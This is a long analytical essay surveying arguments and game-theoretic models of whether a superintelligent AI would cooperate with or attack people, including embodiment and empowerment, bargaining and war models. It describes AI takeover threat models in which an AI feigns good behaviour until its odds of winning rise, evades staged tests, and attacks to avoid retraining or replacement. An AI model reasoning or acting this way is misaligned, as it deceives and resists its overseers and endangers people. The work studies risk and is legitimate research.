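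Soares compares people to farm animals. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and he thinks the number of cows might fall in the same way if laboratories learn to grow meat. Similarly, he expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn the matter in their bodies into a better trading partner. Horses that are no longer economically useful survive because some people enjoy having them around. People could survive the same way, but only if the AI cared about them.

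Even if people were no threat themselves, they might also build another superintelligence that could be. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the first AI than making all its infrastructure safe from any future rival. He also thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring everyone closely enough to stop them from building one, since they would try to evade the monitoring.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the AI would not control when it had to act. If people were close to building a rival, even a young AI might feel forced to act before it was ready. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think having several superintelligences would remove this motive. Once they had agreed how to divide the available resources, they would not want newcomers demanding a share. This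 is a problem for Neyer's suggestion that people would be safer among many different agents, because those agents might agree to stop people from building more.

The fear of rivals also complicates the case for keeping people as repairers. People who can make processors for an AI can also make them for its competitors. An AI that needed such people might therefore keep them alive but tightly restrict what they could build, which would be coercion rather than cooperation. It would also have a reason to learn to replace them.

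Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many strange goals, perhaps thousands or millions, and they think keeping people alive, happy and free would not be the best way to achieve any of them. Whatever its goals, the AI would prefer plans that were likely to succeed. It would therefore tend to choose fast plans, which leave less time for something to go wrong, and plans that leave few important decisions to other agents. Neyer thinks other agents make an AI more likely to survive because they can repair it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that depending on other agents is itself a weakness, and that a capable AI would want infrastructure that worked without them.

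### How much would there be to gain?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Soares's post that the argument needs numbers. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI down, but probably by closer to a month than a year. He also thought an advanced civilisation could protect itself from people using a negligible share of its resources. Another commenter added that an AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent police officers to every human.

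If Christiano is right, even a very weak preference for people's survival could determine whether an AI takes their resources. In Theorem 3, the agent is certain to go after a region's resources only if they are worth more to it than the most it could lose by ruining the region. If people's resources would increase what an AI could achieve by one part in a trillion, the theorem would not apply to an AI that cared about people's survival even slightly more than that. Christiano observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies spend far more than this on protecting the environment and many other things that do little for their own survival.

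If stripping the Earth added a billionth to what an AI could achieve, a slightly greater than one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything by trying would deter it. Equally, a one-in-a-billion chance that people would build a dangerous rival could be enough to make killing them the better option. When the material gain is this small, the outcome depends almost entirely on risks and preferences that nobody can estimate this precisely.

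Christiano did not find this very reassuring. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was war between powerful AI systems, in which a system that grabbed resources a few days earlier could get a much larger share of them. An AI that was still weak might also kill many people while taking over, because it could not be sure of controlling them otherwise. In both cases, the AI could lose to its opponents, unlike the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

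Soares replied that his post concerned only an utterly indifferent AI, and that whether a real AI would care a little was a separate question. He didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. But he expected such an AI to replace people with an optimised imitation, much as the agent in the Bit Universe would overwrite the people's 0 with a 1.

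### Would an agent pursue whatever helped it?

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims. The first, which Thorstad calls goal realization, is that certain things, such as power, would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second, goal pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first. Thorstad denies that it follows, because agents have several goals and may be unwilling to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

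A forecast of catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit. The claim is that many agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly any want to rule the world. Evidence that AI systems would seek some power is therefore not evidence that they would seek this much.

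The best reply is that an indifferent agent has none of the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing the bank. Having many goals wouldn't restrain it if none of them concerned people. A program that wanted digits of pi, large prime numbers and symmetrical crystals would have three reasons to take people's electricity, and would leave it to them only if taking it was dangerous or used too many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define the agent in their model as one that always carries out the strategy with the highest utility, so it pursues its goals by definition. Thorstad accepted in 2024 that an AI with no concern for humanity would plausibly treat it badly, and compared this to the way he grinds coffee beans every morning.

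This reply works best for agents that always want more. A program whose only goal was to compute the first million digits of pi would have little use for the whole Earth, so Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim about resources on goals that an AI can never completely satisfy. The reply also assumes that the agent looks for the best plan. In 1956 Herbert Simon proposed agents that accept any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider this kind of design promising, but warn that such an agent might decide that the easiest way to meet its target is to build one that maximises.

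Thorstad also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume very little about what an agent wants, we can expect it to favour only a few things, including keeping its options open and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. This gives an agent a possible reason to keep people around even if it doesn't care about them. But people who are free to make their own decisions also leave more of the future to chance from the agent's point of view, so the two tendencies could conflict.

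Despite this reply, Thorstad can still ask why anyone should expect real AI systems to be indifferent. He points out that an AI could have the wrong goals in ways that hardly matter, for example by placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To be dangerous in the way Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe, it would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that the gains outweighed the harm. Thorstad calls the second possibility rapid swamping, and it is the situation in Theorem 3.

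Thorstad doubts that the known failures of AI systems support either possibility. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He considers such agents too simple to be much evidence about systems that have learned from a large part of human writing. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no, because the goal was to reduce suffering and save lives.

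This shows that GPT-4o could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do if it could carry out such a plan itself. An indifferent agent could give the same answer, since it might understand why people objected and still give their objections no weight. Thorstad (2024) also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, but argues that those who predict disaster must show that the motivation would be missing.

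Soares thinks an AI would not care about people unless somebody learned how to make it care. He considers making it care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, almost as hard as giving it the right goals. Christiano thought this overconfident. He argued that minds acquire their preferences in messy ways, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it and that it had dealt with from the beginning.

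## Whether needs shared with people could make an AI considerate

Most of the arguments so far take an AI's final goals as given and concern which plans serve them. On a third view, a body also affects what an agent comes to want. Much of what people want starts with hunger, cold, tiredness and pain, and someone who has been hungry finds it easier to care about another person's hunger. A machine that had to look after its own body might likewise come to care about others with bodies to look after, including people. The case for cooperation would then not depend on showing that helping people was the best plan for achieving the machine's other goals.

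### From fragility to a drive for self-maintenance

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, define embodiment by two conditions taken from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first, "being-in-the-world", means the agent is part of its environment. Its sensors, its moving parts and the process that chooses its actions are physical, so events around it can change them. A scratch on a robot's camera changes what the robot sees, and a weak battery may loosen its grip.

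"Being-towards-death" means that the agent drifts towards failure unless it acts. The framework represents failure as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. A glass jar is easy to break and nearly impossible to put back together, and an agent must keep spending energy to avoid breaking down in the same way. Software may be less mortal than the machines it runs on, because a program that someone can restore from a backup hasn't reached a terminal state.

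In biology, homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps conditions such as its temperature and blood sugar within survivable limits. Christov-Moore and colleagues use the word for any agent that actively keeps itself away from terminal states, and they infer from their two conditions that an embodied agent will have a drive to do this. They also describe how the drive might feel, or at least function. The agent would register changes as good or bad depending on whether they made its survival look more or less likely. A threat it couldn't deal with immediately would act as stress, prompting it to revise its plans or its picture of the world.

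However, the two conditions imply only that the agent will fail if it does nothing, not that it will try to prevent this. A car, for example, rusts without doing anything about it. Today's AI systems seem to be more like the car, as Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). If the electricity fails, the program stops, and the data centre's staff restart it. He doubts that a robot body would change this much, since a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only a charged battery, whereas an organism must constantly rebuild itself.

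An AI with a goal about the future would still have the reason to survive that Bostrom describes, but it would value survival only as a means to that goal. The framework requires the AI to value survival for its own sake, so either designers would have to build in that drive or a selection process would have to produce it.

### Keeping options open

An agent can't foresee everything it will need in order to survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues think it should therefore keep as much control over its future as it can, which they measure by its empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005, and Polani is also one of Christov-Moore's co-authors. An agent's empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between its actions and what it later senses:

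E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state it senses afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that it picks each action. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the result:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is uncertainty measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Because the formula takes the maximum over p(a), empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

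Suppose that a robot at a fork can turn left into a red room or right into a blue one. If it picks each half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which colour it will see next. Knowing its choice removes all of that uncertainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If its wheels slip and take it into the wrong room one time in ten, knowing its choice still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. Its empowerment is zero if its motor fails and both actions leave it where it is, or if it can move but its camera can't tell red from blue.

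By definition, an agent in a terminal state has zero empowerment, because nothing it does there makes any difference. But an agent that seeks empowerment may not avoid terminal states, depending partly on how far ahead it looks. In a maze where every path leads to another fork, except for one that ends at a cliff, a robot looking one step ahead has two possible outcomes at every fork, including the one before the cliff, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. If it looks two steps ahead, it has four possible outcomes at an ordinary fork, or 2 bits. At the fork before the cliff it has only three, or about 1.58 bits, because a robot that goes over the cliff stays wrecked whatever it does next.

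A robot that looked two steps ahead would therefore prefer the safer fork. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect that agents with more empowerment will generally survive better, but they don't prove it, and they point out that an agent sometimes has to give up control temporarily, as animals do when they sleep. Empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent wants, unlike POWER, another formal measure, which averages how well an agent can do over many possible goals.

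### From an agent's own options to other people's

The agent in the framework so far looks after itself, but Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest several ways it might come to look after others. To maintain its body, it needs a model of that body and of what can affect it, much like the self-other boundary in Neyer's argument. When it meets other embodied agents, it might reuse this model to predict them, and its idea of what is good for itself might start to overlap with its idea of what is good for them. Agents can also gain more control over their futures by pooling resources and sharing information. And since no embodied agent lasts forever, the agent might extend what it counts as itself to include others who will outlive it.

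These are conjectures that don't follow from the two conditions or from the definition of empowerment, and Christov-Moore and colleagues mostly present them as things that may happen. The reuse of the body model is the most distinctive conjecture and the easiest to doubt. A con artist needs to understand a victim's hopes and fears but doesn't have to share them. A machine's model of its own body might also mislead it about ours, so that a robot judging people's needs by its own could notice that someone lacked energy but not that they needed air.

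As for outliving oneself through others, a machine could leave its work to a copy, which people have no way to do.

An agent can also gain empowerment by controlling others. Suppose that an AI can give a technician either of two instructions, and that she does the opposite one time in ten. The numbers are the same as for the robot with slipping wheels, so the AI's instructions give it about 0.53 bits of empowerment. If it frightens her into obeying every time, its empowerment rises to the full 1 bit, while she loses the ability to choose. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can raise its own empowerment by forcing another to serve it. They expect agents' social behaviour to depend heavily on their surroundings and on what kinds of bodies the others have. The framework is therefore compatible with both care and coercion, and we can't use it to predict which to expect from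 a given machine.

Designers could avoid this problem by making the AI value the technician's empowerment as well as its own. But the AI would then be considerate mainly because of the final goal they gave it, rather than because it has a body.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite work by others, including simulations by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, but report no experiment of their own. They propose environments for testing their ideas. In these, an agent might see less precisely as it accumulated damage, its strength might depend on its remaining energy, and it might lose parts of its memory at random. Such tests could show whether agents with fragile bodies learn to help each other more than agents without them do.

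### Subgoals that leave room for other plans

Two AI alignment researchers argued in 2025 that any agent pursuing a subgoal already keeps options open for others as well as for itself. They imagine a cook whose only final goal is to bake one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the cook doesn't care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs smash on the floor. But if the cook has run out of cocoa powder and goes out to buy some, the oven must still work afterwards, or the cook can't bake the cake. The subgoal of buying cocoa therefore comes with a reason not to ruin the other things the cake requires.

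In the next version of the example, the cook works in a restaurant. The final goal is the restaurant's long-term success, and baking the cake is one task among many. The cook doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, and so avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that another dish might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, so the cook puts the eggs back where the others will look for them. Nearly every dish requires clean plates and free counter space. A cook whose only goal is the cake might take as much of both as possible, but a cook who wants the restaurant to succeed leaves them for others and wipes down a counter when it's convenient.

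The chefs all want the same thing, but they might still be willing to ruin a taxi driver in another city. The next step in the argument is meant to extend their consideration to people with other goals. If agents with very different final goals need many of the same things, then an agent that avoids interfering with those shared subgoals will rarely get in anyone's way. The two researchers call this general corrigibility. (AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) They also suggest building an AI with no final goal, whose highest goals would have the same restrictions as a subgoal. On this view, everyone's need for electricity is a reason to leave some for other people, whereas instrumental convergence is usually taken as a reason to expect competition for it.

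One critic replied that such an AI would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these help with almost any goal, and saw no reason why it would respect agents with different final goals. The answer was that the AI would build batteries only in ways that didn't interfere with other plans, and would make them easy for others to use. On this account, agents with different goals converge mainly on restrictions like these. If roughly the same restrictions arise when an agent breaks any large task into smaller ones, an AI could follow them without knowing what anybody ultimately wants.

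This answer assumes the point in dispute, that the AI would count a stranger's plans among those it must not obstruct. The restaurant cook protects the other chefs' work because it contributes to the cook's own final goal, but a stranger's work may not contribute to that goal. Similarly, the restrictions that keep a kitchen usable for chefs do not make it comfortable for cockroaches. Another critic described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others thought it harmless because no people were nearby, and did not consider the squirrels and birds trying to sleep.

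Conflict also gives an agent reason to be inconsiderate. An agent fighting an opponent wants to obstruct the opponent's subgoals, and doing so, for example by bombing factories, usually harms bystanders too. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore everyone else's subgoals without consequences for itself.

The proposal might still make the designers' task easier, because they would have to tell the AI whose plans to respect but perhaps not what those people value, which is much harder to specify. It is a design idea rather than a prediction about how AI systems will turn out. The two researchers suggested training a system to work alongside many copies of itself on a wide range of tasks, to see whether it learned the right restrictions, but they had not yet tried this.

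### Many values in place of one

Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, thinks it is a mistake to imagine an intelligent agent with a single final goal. Living things evolved many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it, and pain, fear, curiosity and attachment guide it in other ways. These mechanisms often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage. An animal creeping towards food will run if it hears a twig snap, because its fear is stronger than its hunger. Similarly, a plan that is extreme by one standard will usually conflict with another.

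He adds that an agent with one overriding goal couldn't work out what to do. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and how its remedies might interfere with one another. People cope because their values direct their attention to the few things that matter. On this view, an agent that discarded all values but one would have too many possibilities to consider to carry out the plans that Bostrom and Omohundro fear.

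But chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. They learn to estimate which positions are promising, which makes them better at winning without changing their goal. An AI could likewise have thousands of rules of thumb about rust and termites and use them all to make paperclips. It would also need to remove only the obstacles that were easiest to remove. As in the reply to Thorstad, having many values would protect people only if some of those values concerned people.

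Heylighen suggests that language models would get such values from their training. They learn from human writing and from human ratings of their answers, so they take in human standards along with human knowledge. He claims that a model planning a paperclip factory would never propose people as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step. He is less confident about more ordinary wrongdoing, such as a model looking for material to blackmail a user's boss in order to save the user's job, and he relies on further training to prevent it. His argument works best against bizarre plans. It is weaker against theft, blackmail and seizing power, which are common in human writing, because that writing mostly condemns them but also describes in detail how people do them.

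If a language model were considerate, it would owe this to human culture and not to bodily needs it shared with people. Heylighen finds it reassuring that AI lacks such needs. He thinks that competing for food and territory made organisms selfish and inclined to dominate. Because people instead choose AI systems for their usefulness, he expects these systems to be submissive, and he worries more about models that flatter unstable users than about models that try to rule. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope to make AI trustworthy by giving it a stake in its own survival, but on Heylighen's account such a stake is where the selfishness of living things began.

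### What selection would favour

Another researcher argued in 2023 that AI systems may become selfish even if no one gives them a drive to survive. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well.

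Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will probably make more money, and other firms will imitate it. Or suppose a company can easily switch off one of its AI systems, but relies on another so much in its daily business that switching it off would be disruptive. When the company wants to cut costs, it is more likely to keep the second system. These systems are "selfish" only in the sense that they behave in ways that help them spread and leave others worse off, whether or not they want anything.

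Biologists have explained cooperation between organisms in several ways, but the main explanations may not extend to AI and people. Animals return favours, which makes sense for an AI only as long as people have favours to offer. They also help their relatives. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours an act of help if

rb > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the one who receives the help and c is the cost to the one who gives it. If an AI and a person have an r of zero, no benefit is large enough to justify any cost. Two copies of the same AI are as closely related as possible, so this kind of selection would encourage AI systems to help each other and leave people out.

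Heylighen would agree that competition makes organisms selfish, but he disagrees that AI systems compete in the same way. As long as people decide which systems to copy, they can favour helpful ones, much as farmers have bred docile cattle. But they can judge only what they notice, so a system that merely seems helpful can be copied as often as one that is. People would also have less influence if AI systems designed their own successors. Selection would therefore not necessarily make AI systems selfish, and the researcher who made the argument from selection thinks that laws, well-designed motives and institutions that reward cooperation could counter the pressure towards selfishness.

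### Machines that need a different environment

A more pessimistic argument, called substrate-needs convergence, starts from the same fragility as Christov-Moore and colleagues do. Its advocates consider an AI that maintains itself completely, with its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Its parts wear out, so it has to keep making new ones, which will differ slightly from the old. Some will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that make it easier to produce more parts like them, and these will become more common. Over time, the system will tend to turn its environment into one that suits its hardware. Unlike instrumental convergence, which concerns what an agent would plan to do, this change could happen without anyone, including the AI, planning it.

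Hardware and human bodies need different conditions. Our bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions that work only near room temperature, while computer hardware is useful because it hardly reacts with anything. Hardware can therefore tolerate conditions that would kill us, and manufacturing it requires such conditions. The advocates accept that an AI could monitor temperature and pressure, but they argue that it couldn't keep track of the countless subtler effects of its parts, and that the harmful changes it failed to detect would be the ones that spread. They conclude that human extinction would be inevitable, and one of them estimates that it would take less than 500 years.

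That conclusion is much stronger than the reasoning behind it. Even if selection pushes a system in a certain direction, the system might be able to resist, and nobody can check the figure of 500 years against experience. Chip factories need clean air and water, as people do, so the two sets of needs partly overlap. Still, the argument exposes a gap in the case for care. Two agents can both be fragile but need incompatible things, as a polar bear and a camel do, and the better each looks after itself, the worse their shared environment may become for the other.

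The argument also applies only to an AI that can already make all its own parts. While people still run the mines and factories, the AI's supply of parts depends on conditions in which people can live and work.

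## How relative power decides between cooperation and conflict

An AI that ran its own mines and chip factories might still leave people alone, because an attack on them could fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the AI's choice depends on whether it expects to gain more from cooperation or aggression, allowing for the chance of losing. He considers AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. He thinks these systems are less threatening than the usual analysis of very powerful AI suggests, because they are less likely to win a conflict and therefore have less reason to start one.

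### When an attack is worth the risk

Let c be the value an AI places on continuing to cooperate, w the value of winning a conflict and l the value of losing it. If its chance of winning is p, attacking is worth pw + (1 − p)l on average. The AI therefore does better to attack when

p > (c − l)/(w − l)

Suppose that winning is worth 100 to an AI and losing is worth 0. Its threshold then depends only on what it gets by cooperating:

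| What the AI gets by cooperating | c | It attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| A fair part of what it wants | 60 | 60% |
| Nearly everything, because its goals are easy to satisfy | 95 | 95% |
| Very little, because its goals grow with its resources | 1 | 1% |

An AI whose only goal was to keep one museum in good repair could get nearly all it wanted by cooperating, so it would attack only if it were almost sure of winning. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might attack even with a 1 in 50 chance of winning.

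Shulman makes two proposals in case nobody can build reliably safe AI. One is to build systems that people can satisfy with few resources, which would make c almost as large as w. The other is for people to commit credibly to narrowing the gap between what a potentially dangerous AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. If a better offer raised c from 60 to 80, for example, the AI would cooperate unless its chance of winning exceeded 80 per cent. But to deter the paperclip maker from taking an even chance of victory, people would have to offer it half of everything it could win.

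People could also try to make losing worse. If defeat were worth −100 instead of 0, an AI with a c of 60 would fight only if its chance of winning were above 80 per cent. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) doubt that legal penalties would do much to make losing worse, because companies own the AI systems they make. An AI with goals its owner doesn't want already expects the owner to shut it down or reprogram it, so a court could threaten little that was worse. The same expectation makes cooperation less attractive. If the AI expects to be shut down whatever it does, c equals l and the threshold falls to zero.

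Dependence on people lowers w, the value of winning. To put numbers on Neyer's argument, suppose an AI would soon break down if it killed its technicians, so that winning was worth only 50 to it. If it valued cooperation at 60, it would not attack even if it was certain to win.

### Whether the AI would believe the offer

An AI must consider whether people would keep their side of a bargain. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagines an AI confined to a box. It thinks that if it tries to escape, it has an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 per cent chance that people will catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate and receive a modest reward.

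Salamon thinks that many agents would take the reward. She says that most people, when asked, would rather have a happy life for certain than a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years. She also considers an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe would hold them all, the AI would rather have that trillionth for certain than gamble on getting everything. If the maximum would fill the universe, a 10 per cent chance of everything is far better for the AI than a trillionth.

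Let r be the AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay, and suppose that not getting paid is as bad for it as losing. It then attacks when

p > r(c − l)/(w − l)

An AI with a c of 95 that gives people an even chance of keeping their word has a threshold of 47.5 per cent, half what it was before. As c approaches w, the threshold approaches r, so an AI that is very easy to satisfy attacks only if it thinks it is more likely to win than to receive what people promised. Salamon concludes that bargains would work only in a middle range of power. People don't need to bargain with an AI that is much weaker than they are, and a very powerful one would trust its own strength more than their promises. She adds that people can make small promises more believable, especially ones they can keep quickly.

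*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) puts prices on such a bargain. It describes an AI for which x dollars have a utility of

u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

The AI's utility can never exceed 1, and a few hundred dollars is enough to bring it most of the way to that limit. If the AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and a 51 per cent chance of receiving any payment that people promise it, an offer of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, is enough to make it cooperate. If it were certain of payment, about $70 would be enough. But if it put the chance of payment at 49 per cent, no sum would be large enough. By contrast, an AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted people completely.

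In such a bargain, instrumental convergence favours cooperation, since almost any AI has a reason to earn money. Whether the AI has a stronger reason to steal depends on its attitude to risk, which developers would have to train into it. Too much caution could also be a problem, since an extremely risk-averse AI might prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies measure how risk-averse their systems are and start testing ways to make them more so.

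### Waiting for better odds

An AI's chance of winning a conflict can change. Suppose an AI values cooperation at 60 and has a 20 per cent chance of winning this year, which will rise by 10 percentage points a year. It has good reason to cooperate for now. In five years its chance will be 70 per cent and it will have reason to attack, even though its goals and the offer from people will not have changed.

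Its good behaviour in the meantime would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do later. To tell it apart from an AI that would never attack, people would need to see what it did when it believed an attack would succeed. They could stage an opportunity, but a capable AI might suspect a test and decline for that reason.

A patient AI could keep cooperating even after it passed its threshold. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, attacking now is worth 70, but if the AI expects a 90 per cent chance in two years, waiting is worth 90. However, people might retrain or replace it before then. If it puts the chance of that at 30 per cent and considers it as bad as losing, waiting is worth only 63, so it does better to attack at once. With these numbers, it waits only if the chance of being retrained or replaced is below about 22 per cent.

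Salib and Goldstein expect companies to have a strong incentive to replace AIs whose goals only partly overlap with their owners', because an AI with 40 per cent overlap is worth much less to its owner than one with 80 per cent. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would attack people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. This motive could make even a weak AI aggressive. If an AI values cooperation at 60 but sees an even chance that people will replace it anyway, cooperation is worth only 30 to it, and its threshold for attacking falls to 30 per cent.

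An AI that attacks early is more likely to lose. Replacing systems frequently might therefore make attacks more common but less dangerous. An AI left in place might behave well until it was nearly certain to win.

### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

So far the AI has chosen between attacking and accepting whatever people offer. In practice, the two sides could negotiate. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. An AI and humanity both want resources that total 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything that is left, but the war destroys a proportion d. The AI expects p(1 − d) from a war and humanity expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so by avoiding war the two sides have an extra d to share. Both prefer a deal to war if the AI's share x satisfies

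p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI and humanity each expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both of them.

In this model, a deal that both sides prefer to war always exists as long as war would destroy some resources, but its terms depend on power. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, its share has to be between 72 and 92 per cent. If it has a 99 per cent chance and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, people can expect to keep between about 1 and 2 per cent. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human power, because as the gap widens, the stronger side loses less from a war and has less reason to bargain.

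A similar disagreement arose in a discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. One view was that AI systems would compromise, since social scientists generally find that war does more harm than compromise. Another was that a single powerful agent with no concern for people would probably try to take control of them, though the outcome would be hard to predict if the AI systems couldn't coordinate or cared somewhat about people. The bargaining model is compatible with both views, because the first is about a war that would do great harm to those fighting it and the second is about an agent that would lose little by fighting.

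### How negotiations break down

Wars happen even though both sides could do better by making a deal. According to Goldstein, one reason is that they disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the AI and humanity each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects war to yield 56 per cent of the original resources. Together they would need 112 per cent to accept peace, which is more than there is to share. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 125 per cent.

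Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree widely about who would win a war. A score on a multiple-choice test of an AI's abilities can't be turned into a chance of military victory, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. He accepts that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and so arrive at the same estimate. But they might also analyse the evidence in very different ways, and people who think of AI as a docile tool might assume that they couldn't lose. Each side would also have reason to bluff. An AI could prove its strength by showing people how it would shut down their power grid, but they would then repair the weakness.

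The other reason is a commitment problem, the difficulty of reaching a bargain when one side will later be able and willing to break it. A simple example has two years, each with resources worth 1. A war in the first year would decide who got the resources of both years, but would destroy a fifth of them. Humanity has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war in the first year and only a 10 per cent chance in the second.

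If humanity attacks now, it expects 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.44. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 this year. Next year the AI will be able to get 0.72 by fighting and will refuse to accept less, which leaves humanity at most 0.28. Humanity therefore does better to attack, because peace is worth at most 1.28 to it. Yet both sides would prefer a deal that gave humanity 80 per cent of the resources in both years. Humanity would get 1.6 instead of 1.44, and the AI would get 0.4 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from a war now. The AI would willingly promise this now, but next year it would have an incentive to demand more.

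In this example people start the war. Goldstein points out that the AI could foresee this and strike first. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Gradual changes in power are easier to bargain over. If humanity's chance of winning fell only from 90 to 80 per cent, humanity could get up to 1.84 from peace, far more than from war. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in AI ability, which might come from unexpected new skills or self-improvement.

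Some deals would change who was stronger. An AI that agreed to an off switch would become weaker and could no longer prevent people from breaking the rest of the agreement. People would face the same problem if they let an AI improve itself. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities to keep power stable, but an AI would have reason to resist the cap. People could impose it more easily while they were still much stronger.

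### Keeping a war limited

If a war did start, both sides might want to restrain it. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Both get 0.4 if they both fight a limited war and 0.1 if they both fight a total one. If only one restrains itself, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other probably will too.

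Human enemies have sometimes limited a war without an explicit agreement, by stopping at an obvious line such as a coast or by refusing to use nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these obvious solutions focal points. Goldstein fears that a war with AI would have few of them. People might spare an enemy's civilians so that the enemy spares theirs, but an AI may have no civilians. Its data centres may also be inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing residents.

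Embodiment might help to limit conflict. Goldstein suggests that AI systems with physical bodies, especially partly biological ones, would have "literal skin in the game", which could make it easier to agree on limits to weapons. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict could focus on a border. A program in a data centre is already somewhat vulnerable, since it can lose buildings and power stations, so the two sides could, for example, agree to spare each other's electricity supply. But an AI with copies on several continents might fear losing one data centre much less than people would fear losing a city.

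### Trade as a way to keep promises

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more attractive. They argue that under present law people and advanced AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to attack whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. We can illustrate this with the following payoffs to either side:

| | The other side stays peaceful | The other side attacks |
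|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Attacking is better in both columns, so both sides attack and get 1 each instead of 3. A treaty against attacking would not help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it in court. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would help, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful. The AI's gain from the right would also roughly equal people's loss, so there would be little overall gain to give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

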